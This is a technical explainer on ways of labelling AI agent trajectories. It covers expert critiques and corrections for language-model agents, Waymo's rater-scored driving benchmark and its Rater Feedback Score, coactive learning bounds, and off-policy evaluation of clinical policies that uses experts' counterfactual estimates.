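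In the service tasks, Gemma 4 31B acted as the expert, simulated the customer and did part of the grading, so students could have improved by learning that model's preferences. But critiques also helped in WebShop, where success depends on whether the purchased item meets the request.

### What the labeller has to know, and what to keep

The answer key mattered more than the detailed instructions. Withholding the key in the service tasks lowered the three smaller students' scores by an average of 7.5 points, ranging from 2.6 for Nemotron to 12.4 for Gemma 4 E2B. Replacing the detailed instructions with a short question while the key was available lowered scores by only 2.7 points on average. A written reason does not make up for a labeller who is unsure what the right action was. Without the key, all three students still did better than before training, but the two Gemma students did worse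 than they had with plain corrections from an expert that knew the answers.

Labels on *correct* turns were also useful. CAFT gives them a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones. Raising that weight to half lowered the two student models' scores by 7.2 and 5.6 points, and leaving out correct turns entirely lowered Nemotron's score by 7.1 points. An agent that trains only on its mistakes gets worse at the ordinary steps that make up most of a run. Annotators should therefore confirm some good steps as well as correcting bad ones.

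Repeating the procedure on new runs improved all four students in WebShop, by an average of 5.3 points. In the service tasks, the two small Gemma students gained 1.6 and 3.1 points, but Nemotron lost 1.5 and Gemma 4 31B lost 4.0. More rounds of correction do not always help, contrary to what one might expect from DAgger's bound.

CAFT also gave one student, Nemotron, a better start for reinforcement learning. After 300 training steps on the service tasks, the version that began with CAFT scored about 5 points higher on new tasks than the versions that began untrained or were first trained to copy expert runs. The version trained to copy expert runs earned more reward than the untrained one on the training tasks but did no better on new ones, perhaps because it had learned solutions to those particular tasks.

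### Copying whole expert runs or only the useful steps

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller students on the expert's complete runs, which worked well in the service tasks. The two Gemma students reached 50.4% and 53.8%, slightly above their CAFT results, while Nemotron reached 53.3%, well below its CAFT result. A half-and-half mixture of expert runs and CAFT examples was best for the Gemma students (53.7% and 60.1%) but not for Nemotron (56.0%). Lauffer and colleagues also got their best results from a mixture, so corrections seem to work better when added to demonstrations than when replacing them.

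In WebShop, students trained to copy the expert succeeded in 15.0% to 19.1% of tasks, down from 24.3% to 43.1% before training, although the expert succeeded in 53.1%. They kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to explore like the expert but not to judge when to stop.

This failure is probably specific to the set-up, because the training tasks came from only 100 shopping requests and other researchers have cloned WebShop agents successfully. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a student model trained to copy about 4,100 successful GPT-4 runs completed 46.4% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4 itself.

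Lan and colleagues were interested in the runs that GPT-4 had failed, which developers normally throw away. Many contained sensible steps, such as moving to the next page of results when everything on the first was too expensive. To find these steps, the researchers restarted the student from five evenly spaced points in each expert run:

- If the student failed from the beginning but succeeded from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point had probably helped. The student trained on them and on its own successful ending.
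- If the student succeeded from one point but failed from the next, the steps in between had probably done harm. The student did not copy them, but trained on a recovery from the resulting situation if a later restart had found one.

The procedure produces a counterfactual label for a stretch of a run without asking anyone to judge it. The table compares it with other uses of the same expert runs. In ScienceWorld, a test with longer tasks, 500 of the 2,120 expert runs came from a rule-based program and the rest from GPT-4 Turbo.

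| What the student trained on | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All expert runs, including failures | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert runs only | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Successful expert runs and its own successful attempts | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, plus useful steps from failed expert runs | 58.4% | 68.5% |

The methods in the last two rows used the same number of attempts per task, so extra attempts do not explain the gain. Adding runs by GPT-3.5, a weaker and much cheaper model, raised the WebShop result to 62.0%, but this version also allowed nearly twice as many attempts.

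The labels are noisy, since a student can succeed from a given point by luck. They also describe what helps this particular student, which a professional might not call good work. The method also requires an environment that reports success and that developers can restart from any point, so it can work in a shopping simulator but not in a conversation with a real customer.

### Whether human labels would do the same

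Every label in these experiments with language-model agents came from an AI model or a program. Because each study compared several ways of using such data, the results are good evidence about how the form of a label affects training. They don't show whether labels from human experts would produce the same gains, or even whether critiques would still work better than corrections.

The kart experiment shows that training on a person's corrections can work, but it involved simple steering on one track. The students who labelled the robot arm found it hard to express the movements they wanted. Software and customer-service tasks avoid that difficulty because the expert can write out a command or a message. But a person cannot realistically label every turn of hundreds of runs in each round, or take over a software task at turn 20 without first reading the previous 19 turns.

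Either a model or a professional could write the better critiques. Gemma 4 31B had the correct answers and wrote short, uniform sentences in the student's own format. A professional might write longer and less consistent comments, and might rely on facts the agent could not see. But a professional could also explain mistakes in a field that has no answer key.

Correcting the first error and letting the agent continue demands the least of a person, because it requires one judgement at a time. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could also finish runs that an agent has started. Researchers could compare human labels with a model's by having professionals and a model critique the same runs, then training identical student models on each set of critiques. None of these studies did so.

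## Choosing and scoring alternative trajectories

An expert who corrects a run has to come up with the right action. It is often easier to look at several complete trajectories and say which is best, how good each one is, or which are unacceptable. In a benchmark from the driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, a five-second driving plan consists of 20 positions. Few people could write those down, and the students who labelled a robot arm's attempts struggled with only two numbers per step. But an experienced driver can look at three paths drawn on a map and see that one passes too close to a cyclist.

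The drawback is that the expert can only choose from what is on offer. If $C$ is the set of candidates, $u(\tau)$ the value of a trajectory and $\tau^*$ the ideal trajectory, even the best choice falls short of the ideal by

$$u(\tau^*) - \max_{\tau \in C} u(\tau).$$

Adding candidates might reduce this gap, but judging them more carefully does not. Suppose each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being good. All of them would be bad 54% of the time with 12 candidates and 4% of the time with 64. In practice, the candidates usually come from one model and share its blind spots, so extra candidates help less than this calculation suggests.

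Ranking the candidates doesn't show whether any of them is good. A ranking of three dangerous plans looks the same as a ranking of three good ones, whereas scores of 3, 2 and 1 out of 10 for the dangerous plans make it clear that nobody should copy them. If every draft from the airline's agent cancels the ineligible ticket, choosing the best draft still teaches the agent to break the rule.

### How Waymo's raters score three paths

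Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe the Waymo benchmark, which contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. They show rare situations, such as furniture on the road or a cyclist losing control. When the researchers tested their search method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software and human reviewers together kept about 0.03% of it. The labelling has five steps:

1. A labeller watches the whole segment and picks the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the vehicle has begun to respond. The labeller also writes down the reason for the choice.
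2. A machine-learning model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds.
3. Software sorts these by driving decision, such as speed or a change of lane, and keeps a varied sample of usually fewer than 12. It typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths.
4. A labeller selects three of them. At least one has to be appropriate, and the others should show different behaviour that may be worse.
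5. Trained human raters score each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A trajectory that reacts late to a closed lane and then brakes harder than necessary scores 7. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together.

The best of the three paths always scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. This avoids presenting the least bad of three dangerous paths as a good example. If none of the three deserves a 6, someone has to supply another path or leave the scene out.

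The standard deductions are mild. If they are applied literally, a path whose only fault concerns safety scores 8 points, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and wastes time. They also don't distinguish a near miss from a crash. A crash will often involve other faults, and raters can use their discretion to score such combinations, but anyone adapting this rubric for clinical work would need a larger deduction for serious harm.

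The raters also have hindsight, since they can play the scene forward and compare each path with what other road users did next. This makes collisions easier to spot, but raters may mark a path down for a hazard that the agent had no sign of at the critical moment.

### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A new agent will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated paths. The *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) extends the ratings to other plans by giving a plan the score of a rated path that it stays close to. It checks the plan's position at 3 and 5 seconds. If rated path $i$ has the score $s_i$, and the plan is $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ metres from it along the direction of travel and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ metres to the side, the plan earns

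$$r_i(t) = s_i \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}.$$

At full scale, the thresholds $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are 4 m and 1 m at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. They apply in full if the rated path starts at 11 metres per second or faster, and shrink to half for paths that start below 1.4 metres per second. Within both thresholds, the plan gets the full rating. Outside them, the score drops quickly. According to Xu and colleagues, the final score is

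$$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4,\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{3,5\}} \max_i r_i(t)\right).$$

Suppose a rated path has a score of 8 at full scale, and the other two paths would give the plan lower scores. At 3 seconds, the plan is 4.8 m too far ahead, which is 1.2 times the threshold, so it scores $8 \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 5.05$. At 5 seconds, it is within both thresholds and scores 8. The mean is about 6.5.

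The score falls gradually only over a narrow range. A plan that follows a path rated 8 drops to 4 points once its error exceeds the threshold by 30%, which here means an error of 5.2 m. At 3 seconds, the plan would have earned the full 8 if it had been 1.2 m further back.

The published definitions differ in ways that can change the score. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its public competition, matches a plan with the *closest* rated path instead of the one that gives the most points. Where the regions around a path rated 9 and a path rated 5 overlap, a plan could earn either score. *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving model tested on this benchmark, applies the minimum of 4 separately at 3 and 5 seconds, before averaging. If the rated path in the example had started at walking pace, the threshold would halve to 2 m, and the same 4.8 m error would earn only 0.3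 points at 3 seconds. With 8 points at 5 seconds, the final score would be about 4.2 if the minimum is applied after averaging and 6 if it is applied before. Developers who train on the score should check which version their code uses.

### Rater scores compared with distance

The usual alternative to the rater score is the average distance error, which measures how far a plan is from a single reference path. Xu and colleagues compared the two measures across 19 entries to the competition and found only a mild relationship. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a larger error than many entries but a rater score near the top.

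Xu and colleagues criticise distance error for rewarding closeness to the recorded drive. However, Waymo defines the competition's version as the distance to the highest-rated path. If the comparison used that version, it is instead evidence that distance from even the highest-rated path is a poor substitute for ratings of several paths.

The two measures agree better among newer systems. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten, including its own, and the three with the smallest distance errors also have the three highest rater scores. The main exception is FROST-Drive, which had by far the largest average error (3.57 m) but a higher rater score than three systems with errors below 3 m.

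Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that even the recorded drives average only 8.13 out of 10 on the 479 validation scenes with public ratings, so an agent that copied them perfectly would get the same score. Some of the missing points presumably reflect faults in the driving, and others may come from good drives that were not close enough to any of the three rated paths.

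### Training on the ratings

Developers can also use the formula as a reward, because it can score any plan. Rowe and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reproduce recorded drives. They then used reinforcement learning on the 479 rated scenes, which raised the model's score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain was small, but it required fewer than 1,500 rated paths. By comparison, leaving an extra set of Japanese driving recordings out of the initial training lowered the validation score from 8.12 to 7.95.

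Xu and colleagues contrast this with AutoVLA, which used distance error as its reward and gained less from reinforcement learning. They attribute the smaller gain mainly to the reward. The two systems also differed in their training data and in the reasoning they learned to write, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect.

Scores have since risen slightly. In October 2026, Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135 on the hidden test, compared with 8.079 for the best earlier published method. They started with an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and used the ratings of 120 scenes to train a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences each stage of the plan. In November, Sun and colleagues reported 8.110, and *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.005.

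Some agents now score higher than the recorded drives on validation scenes. After fine-tuning, *SWIFT* scored 8.27 on the full set. Seo and Joa's agent scored 8.30 on the 358 scenes they had not used for training. Whether these agents also drive better depends on how reliably the score measures driving quality.

### Where the score can mislead

Three rated paths cover only a small part of what a car could reasonably do. In one example from Xu and colleagues, raters had scored paths that stayed in the lane and a path that changed lanes. A model's plan went between them at high speed and received 4 points because it was not close to any rated path. That score may have been fair, but a sensible plan in the same gap would also have received 4 points. NORA's incomplete lists of reasonable actions caused the same problem.

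The minimum of 4 also hides how bad a plan is. A model that turned right where every rated path turned left received 4 points, and so would a plan that hit a pedestrian. For training, this means that the reward cannot teach an agent which of two bad plans is worse. It also raises the averages. Suppose an agent earns 9 points in 90% of scenes and plans something dangerous in the other 10%. If all scene types are affected equally, its score is

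$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 8.5,$$

which would beat every published result. Developers should therefore report how often an agent falls to the minimum as well as its average.

The test also has the agent make one five-second plan from a recorded situation rather than drive, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the agent decides. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that such tests evaluate an agent in situations the recorded driver reached, not in those its own driving would lead to.

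The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) describes a test of part of this problem in a simulator where other road users react. Waymo had the car follow the rated paths and measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path that raters scored highest also did best on these measures in 82% of cases, while the path with the lowest distance error did so in 51%. This is good evidence that the raters' preferences still hold when traffic reacts. But the car followed paths that people had already rated, so the experiment provides little evidence about new plans that fall between them, or about an agent that must keep replanning as its situation changes.

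### Letting a simulator do the scoring

Software can score far more alternatives than people can. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, bent and stretched each recorded drive into at least 3,072 variants, and up to 32,768 in difficult scenes. A simulator, with no human raters, scored the variants for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, again with traffic that did not react. A driving model then trained on up to 32 good and clearly different variants per scene, and the failures helped it learn to recognise bad plans.

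The researchers kept 2.61 million trajectories from 95,998 of the 103,263 training scenes, which suggests that about 7% of scenes had no candidate that passed every check. In those scenes the model learned only from the recorded drive, which is a reasonable fallback if the driver did well but brings back the original problem if not.

The model scored 95.1 out of 100 on a standard driving test, compared with 94.8 for the system it was based on. The researchers had also changed how the model processed video, and the test used the same kind of formula that had selected the training examples. Such a formula also has limits that human raters don't. Xu and colleagues point out that it needs exact positions for every obstacle, which are hard to provide for a flock of birds, and that it penalises a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash.

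### Marking the paths to avoid

People can also contribute without giving any scores. In *CRESTE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small wheeled robot to navigate parks and city streets without a detailed map. It learned from three hours of demonstrations, but these didn't make clear why a person chose a route. If a person steers straight along a pavement beside grass, the robot cannot tell whether they were avoiding the grass or just taking the shortest route.

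Zhang and colleagues looked for places where the robot's planned path differed from the demonstration. For each one, software generated 10 alternatives by shifting parts of the demonstrated path sideways. A human annotator looked at a camera image and a view from above, and marked the alternatives that showed unwanted behaviour. The researchers call only these unwanted paths counterfactuals, a narrower use of the word than in "counterfactual label". Marking 1 to 5 of them per place was enough to improve training considerably.

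The robot learns a reward $r$ for each spot on the ground. If $J^E$, $J^S$ and $J^\pi$ are the total rewards along the demonstrated path, the marked paths and the robot's own path, training chooses $r$ to make

$$J^E(r) - \left(\alpha J^S(r) + (1-\alpha) J^\pi(r)\right)$$

as large as possible, while the robot looks for the path with the most reward. With $\alpha = 0$, only the demonstrations count. The researchers set it to 0.5 once they had the marked paths, so that the reward had to be low wherever those paths went wrong.

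Adding the marked paths reduced human interventions by about 70%. Near one group of shops that the robot had not seen in training, interventions fell from 10.5 to 3.7 per 100 metres. The researchers drove most routes only twice with each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but interventions fell at all five locations.

This method does not need a good candidate, because the demonstration already provides one. But if the demonstration is wrong, the annotator has no way to say so. Zhang and colleagues note that their method cannot learn which of two bad paths is worse.

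### Offering a slight improvement

An expert can also slightly improve the agent's trajectory, a middle option between judging it and writing an ideal one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) analyzes what an agent can learn from such improvements. Its motivating examples are search engines and film recommendations, where users can seldom produce the best possible answer and find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings.

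In round $t$, the agent receives a task $x_t$ and presents a result $y_t$. The person returns an improved version $\bar y_t$. Let $U$ be the value of a result to that person, which the agent never sees, and $y_t^*$ the best possible result. The feedback condition is

$$U(x_t, \bar y_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \;\geq\; \alpha\left(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\right) - \xi_t.$$

The expert's change has to close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the agent's result and the best one. The term $\xi_t \geq 0$ allows for rounds in which the change closes less of the gap or widens it. Suppose the airline's agent writes a bare refusal worth 4 points, and the ideal reply is worth 10. An expert who adds the reason for the refusal raises the value to 5.5. This closes 1.5 of the 6 missing points, so $\alpha = 0.25$.

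The learning rule is simple. The agent describes each result by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, such as whether a reply gives a reason, and estimates its value by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. It presents the result with the highest estimate. After the feedback, it changes its weights $w$ by the difference between the two versions:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar y_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t).$$

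If the true value is also a weighted sum, with weights $w_*$, and no feature list is longer than $R$ (as a vector), the average shortfall from the best result after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}}.$$

The second term comes from comparing the growth of the agent's weights $w$ with the growth of their agreement with $w_*$. The agent always presents the result it currently values most, so no correction can point in the direction of its current weights, and the length of $w$ grows no faster than $2R\sqrt{T}$. Every real improvement adds to the agreement between $w$ and $w_*$. The improvements can therefore add up to at most $2R\lVert w_* \rVert\sqrt{T}$, and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the second term in the bound on the average shortfall. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no method can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$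 rate in general, even if the person always supplies the best result.

The first term is the effect of unreliable feedback. If $\xi_t$ averages 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the guarantee never gets better than a shortfall of 0.4, however many rounds there are. An expert who makes only small improvements increases the number of rounds needed to reach a given guarantee, but one who sometimes makes a trajectory worse can limit how good the guarantee ever gets.

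A study of 16 students using Google suggests that even indirect feedback is usually reliable. The researchers moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors judged how relevant each result was. The new order was better for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%. The feedback stayed accurate when the researchers deliberately showed some students poor rankings.

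The students were improving search results for their own use, which is much simpler than judging an agent's run. The guarantee also does not cover an agent built on a neural network, because the value of a long trajectory is unlikely to be a weighted sum of features known in advance. A later paper, *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014), cites a study that applied step-by-step improvement beyond ranked lists, to learn which robot-arm movements people prefer.

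### When to rate and when to write

The bound gives a rough way to compare the time needed to improve trajectories with the time needed to write ideal ones. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and reliable feedback, the guarantee is four times weaker than with ideal trajectories ($\alpha = 1$). Since the guarantee improves with the square root of the number of rounds, the agent needs 16 times as many improvements to match it. If an expert needs 16 minutes to write an ideal trajectory, improving saves time only if each improvement takes less than one minute. If each improvement closes half the distance, it can take up to four minutes. These are worst-case figures, but they show that very small improvements are worthwhile only if they are very quick.

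Rating makes most sense when good trajectories are easy to generate and recognise but hard for an expert to write, as in driving. It suits the airline agent less well, because an expert can write a refusal in a minute and the agent's drafts may all contain the same mistake. Raters also need to be able to tell what a trajectory would lead to. They can see on a map that a path ends in a collision, but they have to predict whether an unsent reply would have satisfied a passenger, and sometimes give a numerical estimate.

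Waymo combines the two by setting a minimum score. The expert rates the candidate trajectories and, if none reaches the minimum, improves the best one until it does.

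## Estimating the results of actions nobody took

A rater can see on a map that a driving plan passes too close to a cyclist, but a doctor can't observe how a patient would have done on a higher dose than the one given. Similarly, a hospital considering a new treatment policy has records of how patients fared under the old one, and trying the new one on patients could be dangerous. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the old records to estimate how well the new policy would do. Where the records contain few or no examples of a treatment, experts can estimate the outcomes.

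### Reweighting the old records

In an invented example, a hospital treats patients whose blood potassium is too low. Its doctors give 80% of them a standard dose of potassium and 20% a high dose. A proposed policy would give the high dose to 60%. A treatment scores 1 if the patient's potassium is in the normal range a few hours later, and 0 otherwise.

*Importance sampling* reweights the records so that each treatment counts as much as it would under the new policy. A high-dose record counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and a standard-dose record counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. Suppose the hospital has 100 records, and the treatment worked for 40 of the 80 standard-dose patients and 14 of the 20 high-dose patients. The estimated success rate of the new policy is then

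$$\frac{40 \times 0.5 + 14 \times 3}{100} = 0.62,$$

compared with 0.54 for the old one. In general, with $N$ records of a patient's condition $s_i$, treatment $a_i$ and result $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the *behaviour policy* that produced the records and $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation.

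The estimate becomes unreliable when the records contain few examples of what the new policy would do. If only one patient in 100 had received the high dose, that patient's record would count 60 times. The estimated success rate would be about 0.8 if the treatment worked for that patient and 0.2 if it didn't. The problem gets worse when treatment takes several steps, because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of a patient's ten treatments, that patient's record counts 1,024 times.

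Importance sampling also requires *common support*. The old policy must sometimes have chosen every treatment that the new policy might choose for the same kind of patient:

$$\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0.$$

If the doctors had never given the high dose, no record could represent the 60% of patients who would receive it. The formula would in effect count all of them as failures, and the estimate would be $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ instead of 0.62.

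### How a correct estimate can give the wrong answer

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed that clinicians fill such gaps by estimating what would have happened under another treatment. They showed that adding each estimate to the data as if it were another patient can give a wrong answer, even when the clinician's estimates are exactly right.

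Their example has two equally common states and two actions. In clinical terms, type A patients recover on either of two drugs and type B patients recover on neither, so every policy has a success rate of 1/2. The hospital has one record of each type, and both patients received the old drug. The new policy would give the new drug to type A patients and keep type B patients on the old one. Importance sampling cannot evaluate this policy because the hospital never used the new drug, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. An expert then correctly estimates that the type A patient would also have recovered on the new drug. The table shows the effect of adding this estimate as a third record.

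| Record | Share of this drug among records of this type | Probability under the new policy | Ratio | Result | Ratio × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, old drug | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type A, new drug (expert's estimate) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Type B, old drug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2/3. This is wrong because type A now has two records and type B only one, so the data represent a population in which two thirds of patients recover. More data would not help if experts kept annotating only type A patients. With a thousand patients of each type, the average would still be 2/3.

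Tang and Wiens solve this by dividing the weight of each original record between its real result and the expert's estimates, so that the weights sum to one. Suppose the type A patient's real result gets weight $\alpha$ and the expert's estimate gets $1-\alpha$. The real result contributes nothing, because the new policy never gives type A patients the old drug. The estimate has a ratio of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which cancels its weight, so the patient contributes the estimated result, which is 1.

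The type B patient contributes 0, and the average over the two patients is the correct 1/2.

For a record with treatment $a$, result $r$ and expert estimates $g^{\tilde a}$ for the other treatments $\tilde a$, the general formula is

$$\hat v = w^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}\, r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} w^{\tilde a}\,\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a \mid s)}\, g^{\tilde a}, \qquad \sum_{a'} w^{a'} = 1.$$

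Here $\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)$ is the average weight that treatment $a$ receives across all records of patients in condition $s$, counting both real results and estimates. A treatment without an estimate gets no weight. Tang and Wiens call the method *counterfactual-augmented importance sampling*.

The formula becomes much simpler if experts cover every alternative and all the weights are equal:

$$\hat v = \pi_e(a \mid s)\, r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} \pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)\, g^{\tilde a}.$$

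Suppose the standard dose worked for a potassium patient, and an expert thinks the high dose would have had a 70% chance of working. The new policy gives these doses with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so the patient contributes $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$.

With this method, a treatment needs support only in the combined data, so a policy can include treatments that the hospital has never used. But the answer then depends on the expert. If the expert's estimates for treatment $a$ are wrong by $\varepsilon(s,a)$ on average, the estimated value of the policy is wrong by

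$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_e}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\bar W(a \mid s, a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}\right)\varepsilon(s,a)\right],$$

where $\bar W(a \mid s,a)$ is the average weight on the real result when the patient received $a$. The expression in brackets is the share of the treatment's weight that comes from experts instead of real results. For a treatment that never appears in the records, this share is 1, so nothing reduces the expert's error.

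### What the expert has to predict over several steps

The potassium example asks the expert for the result of one decision. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can require a series of decisions about antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The method then needs an estimate of the patient's *total future reward* if the patient receives the alternative treatment now and the new policy makes every later decision:

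$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_t^{\tilde a}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\middle|\; s_t,\; a_t = \tilde a\right].$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. With equal weights, the calculation works backwards from the last step $T$, starting from $v_{T+1} = 0$:

$$v_t = \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)\,(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1}) + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a_t} \pi_e(\tilde a \mid s_t)\, g_t^{\tilde a}.$$

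A clinician would find it very difficult to make such an estimate. They would have to imagine how the patient responds to the alternative, what the new policy does next, how the patient responds to that, and so on. They would also have to know the new policy well enough to predict its choices, which may be impossible if it is a neural network. Each additional policy would require a new set of estimates. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that clinicians may be unable to provide these estimates.

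They therefore also consider asking what would happen if the patient received this treatment now and *usual* care afterwards. Clinicians can answer this more easily because they have experience of usual care, and the same answers can be used to evaluate several new policies. The researchers also don't have to reveal which policy they are testing, which makes clinicians less likely to favour it. But the answers are about usual care rather than the new policy, so Tang and Wiens use the hospital's records to build a rough model of how patients change under treatment. They use the model to estimate how much the outcome would differ under the new policy, and adjust each answer accordingly. This adjustment is likely to be least reliable for rare treatments, because the records contain little information about them.

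Another difficulty is that experts can need to make a very large number of estimates. With 1,000 patients, 10 decisions per patient and 8 possible treatments per decision, estimating the result of every treatment not chosen would take $7 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 70{,}000$ estimates. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the estimates experts do provide and using it to fill in the rest.

They tested the method in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true value of each policy. A program supplied the "expert" estimates. The table gives averages over 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients. The error is the root mean squared error. The last column shows how often the method correctly judged whether a policy was at least as good as the one that produced the records.

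| Method | Error | Correlation with the true ranking of policies | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without expert estimates | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Estimates added as extra trajectories | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Weighted estimates of the future under the new policy | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Weighted estimates of the future under usual care | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
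| The same, after adjustment | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Adding perfect estimates as extra trajectories gave worse results than using no estimates, so double counting is a problem in practice. The method answered the easier question fairly well, but without adjustment it approved 22.0% of the policies that were worse than existing care. The adjustment reduced this to 4.2% but raised the share of good policies rejected from 8.2% to 14.1%, which is probably a good tradeoff for a hospital.

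Random errors in the estimates did little harm, even when they were large compared with the range of rewards. They tend to cancel out over many estimates, whereas a mistake that experts share does not.

### Limiting the damage from wrong estimates

Clinicians may well share a mistake, such as overestimating a treatment they rarely use. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a way to use estimates that are wrong on average, but considered only single decisions.

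They started from the *doubly robust* method, which combines importance sampling with a reward model, a program trained to predict the result of each treatment for each patient. Let $\hat R(s,a)$ be the prediction, $\hat R(s,\pi_e)$ the average prediction under the new policy, and $\rho_i$ the importance-sampling ratio for patient $i$. The method calculates a value for each patient,

$$\hat v_i = \hat R(s_i, \pi_e) + \rho_i\left(r_i - \hat R(s_i, a_i)\right),$$

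and averages these values over all patients.

The first term predicts how the patient would do under the new policy. The second corrects for the difference between the model's predictions and real results. The method is right on average if either the predictions or the ratios are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

Expert estimates can be used in three places. The names in the table combine the direct method (DM), which uses the reward model, with importance sampling (IS). A plus sign marks the part that uses expert estimates.

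| Version | How it uses expert estimates | Result if the estimates are wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| DM⁺-IS | To train the reward model | Still right on average |
| DM-IS⁺ | As extra results in the correction, with weights that sum to one | Wrong on average |
| DM⁺-IS⁺ | In both | Wrong by the same amount as DM-IS⁺ |

The first version is safest because it uses real results to correct what the model has learned from the experts. In the potassium example, the true success rates are 0.5 for the standard dose and 0.7 for the high dose. If experts are too optimistic about the high dose, a model trained on their estimates might predict 0.9. The first term is then $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$, which is too high. But high-dose patients make up 20% of the records, each have a weight of 3, and have a success rate 0.2 lower than predicted. The correction is $0.2 \times 3 \times (-0.2)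 = -0.12$, which brings the estimate back to 0.62.

In the other two versions, the experts' estimates are also part of the evidence used to check the model. If the experts say 0.9 and the model predicts 0.9, those estimates reveal no error.

The correction still requires weights that sum to one. In a simple simulation, Mandyam and colleagues got an error of 0.317 when they added accurate estimates as ordinary extra records, and 0.108 when they left the estimates out. The reward model doesn't need these weights because it learns the result of a treatment for a given kind of patient, which doesn't depend on how many patients of that kind there are.

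### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that DM⁺-IS is right on average requires common support in the *original* records. If no patient has received the high dose, the correction has no real results to work with. The model's prediction of 0.9 then goes unchecked, and the estimate stays at 0.74. More generally, for a fixed reward model $\hat R^+$ trained with expert estimates, the same calculation gives an average error of

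$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a \mid s)=0} \pi_e(a \mid s)\left(\hat R^+(s,a) - \bar R(s,a)\right)\right],$$

where $\bar R(s,a)$ is the true average result.

This is a serious limit, because hospitals most need expert estimates for treatments they have never used. *CANDOR* introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a recently developed drug. Expert estimates may still be better there than assuming the drug always fails, as importance sampling in effect does, or extrapolating from other treatments with the reward model. But the estimated value of the policy is then only as accurate as the experts' opinion of the drug, and the doubly robust formula does not protect against their errors.

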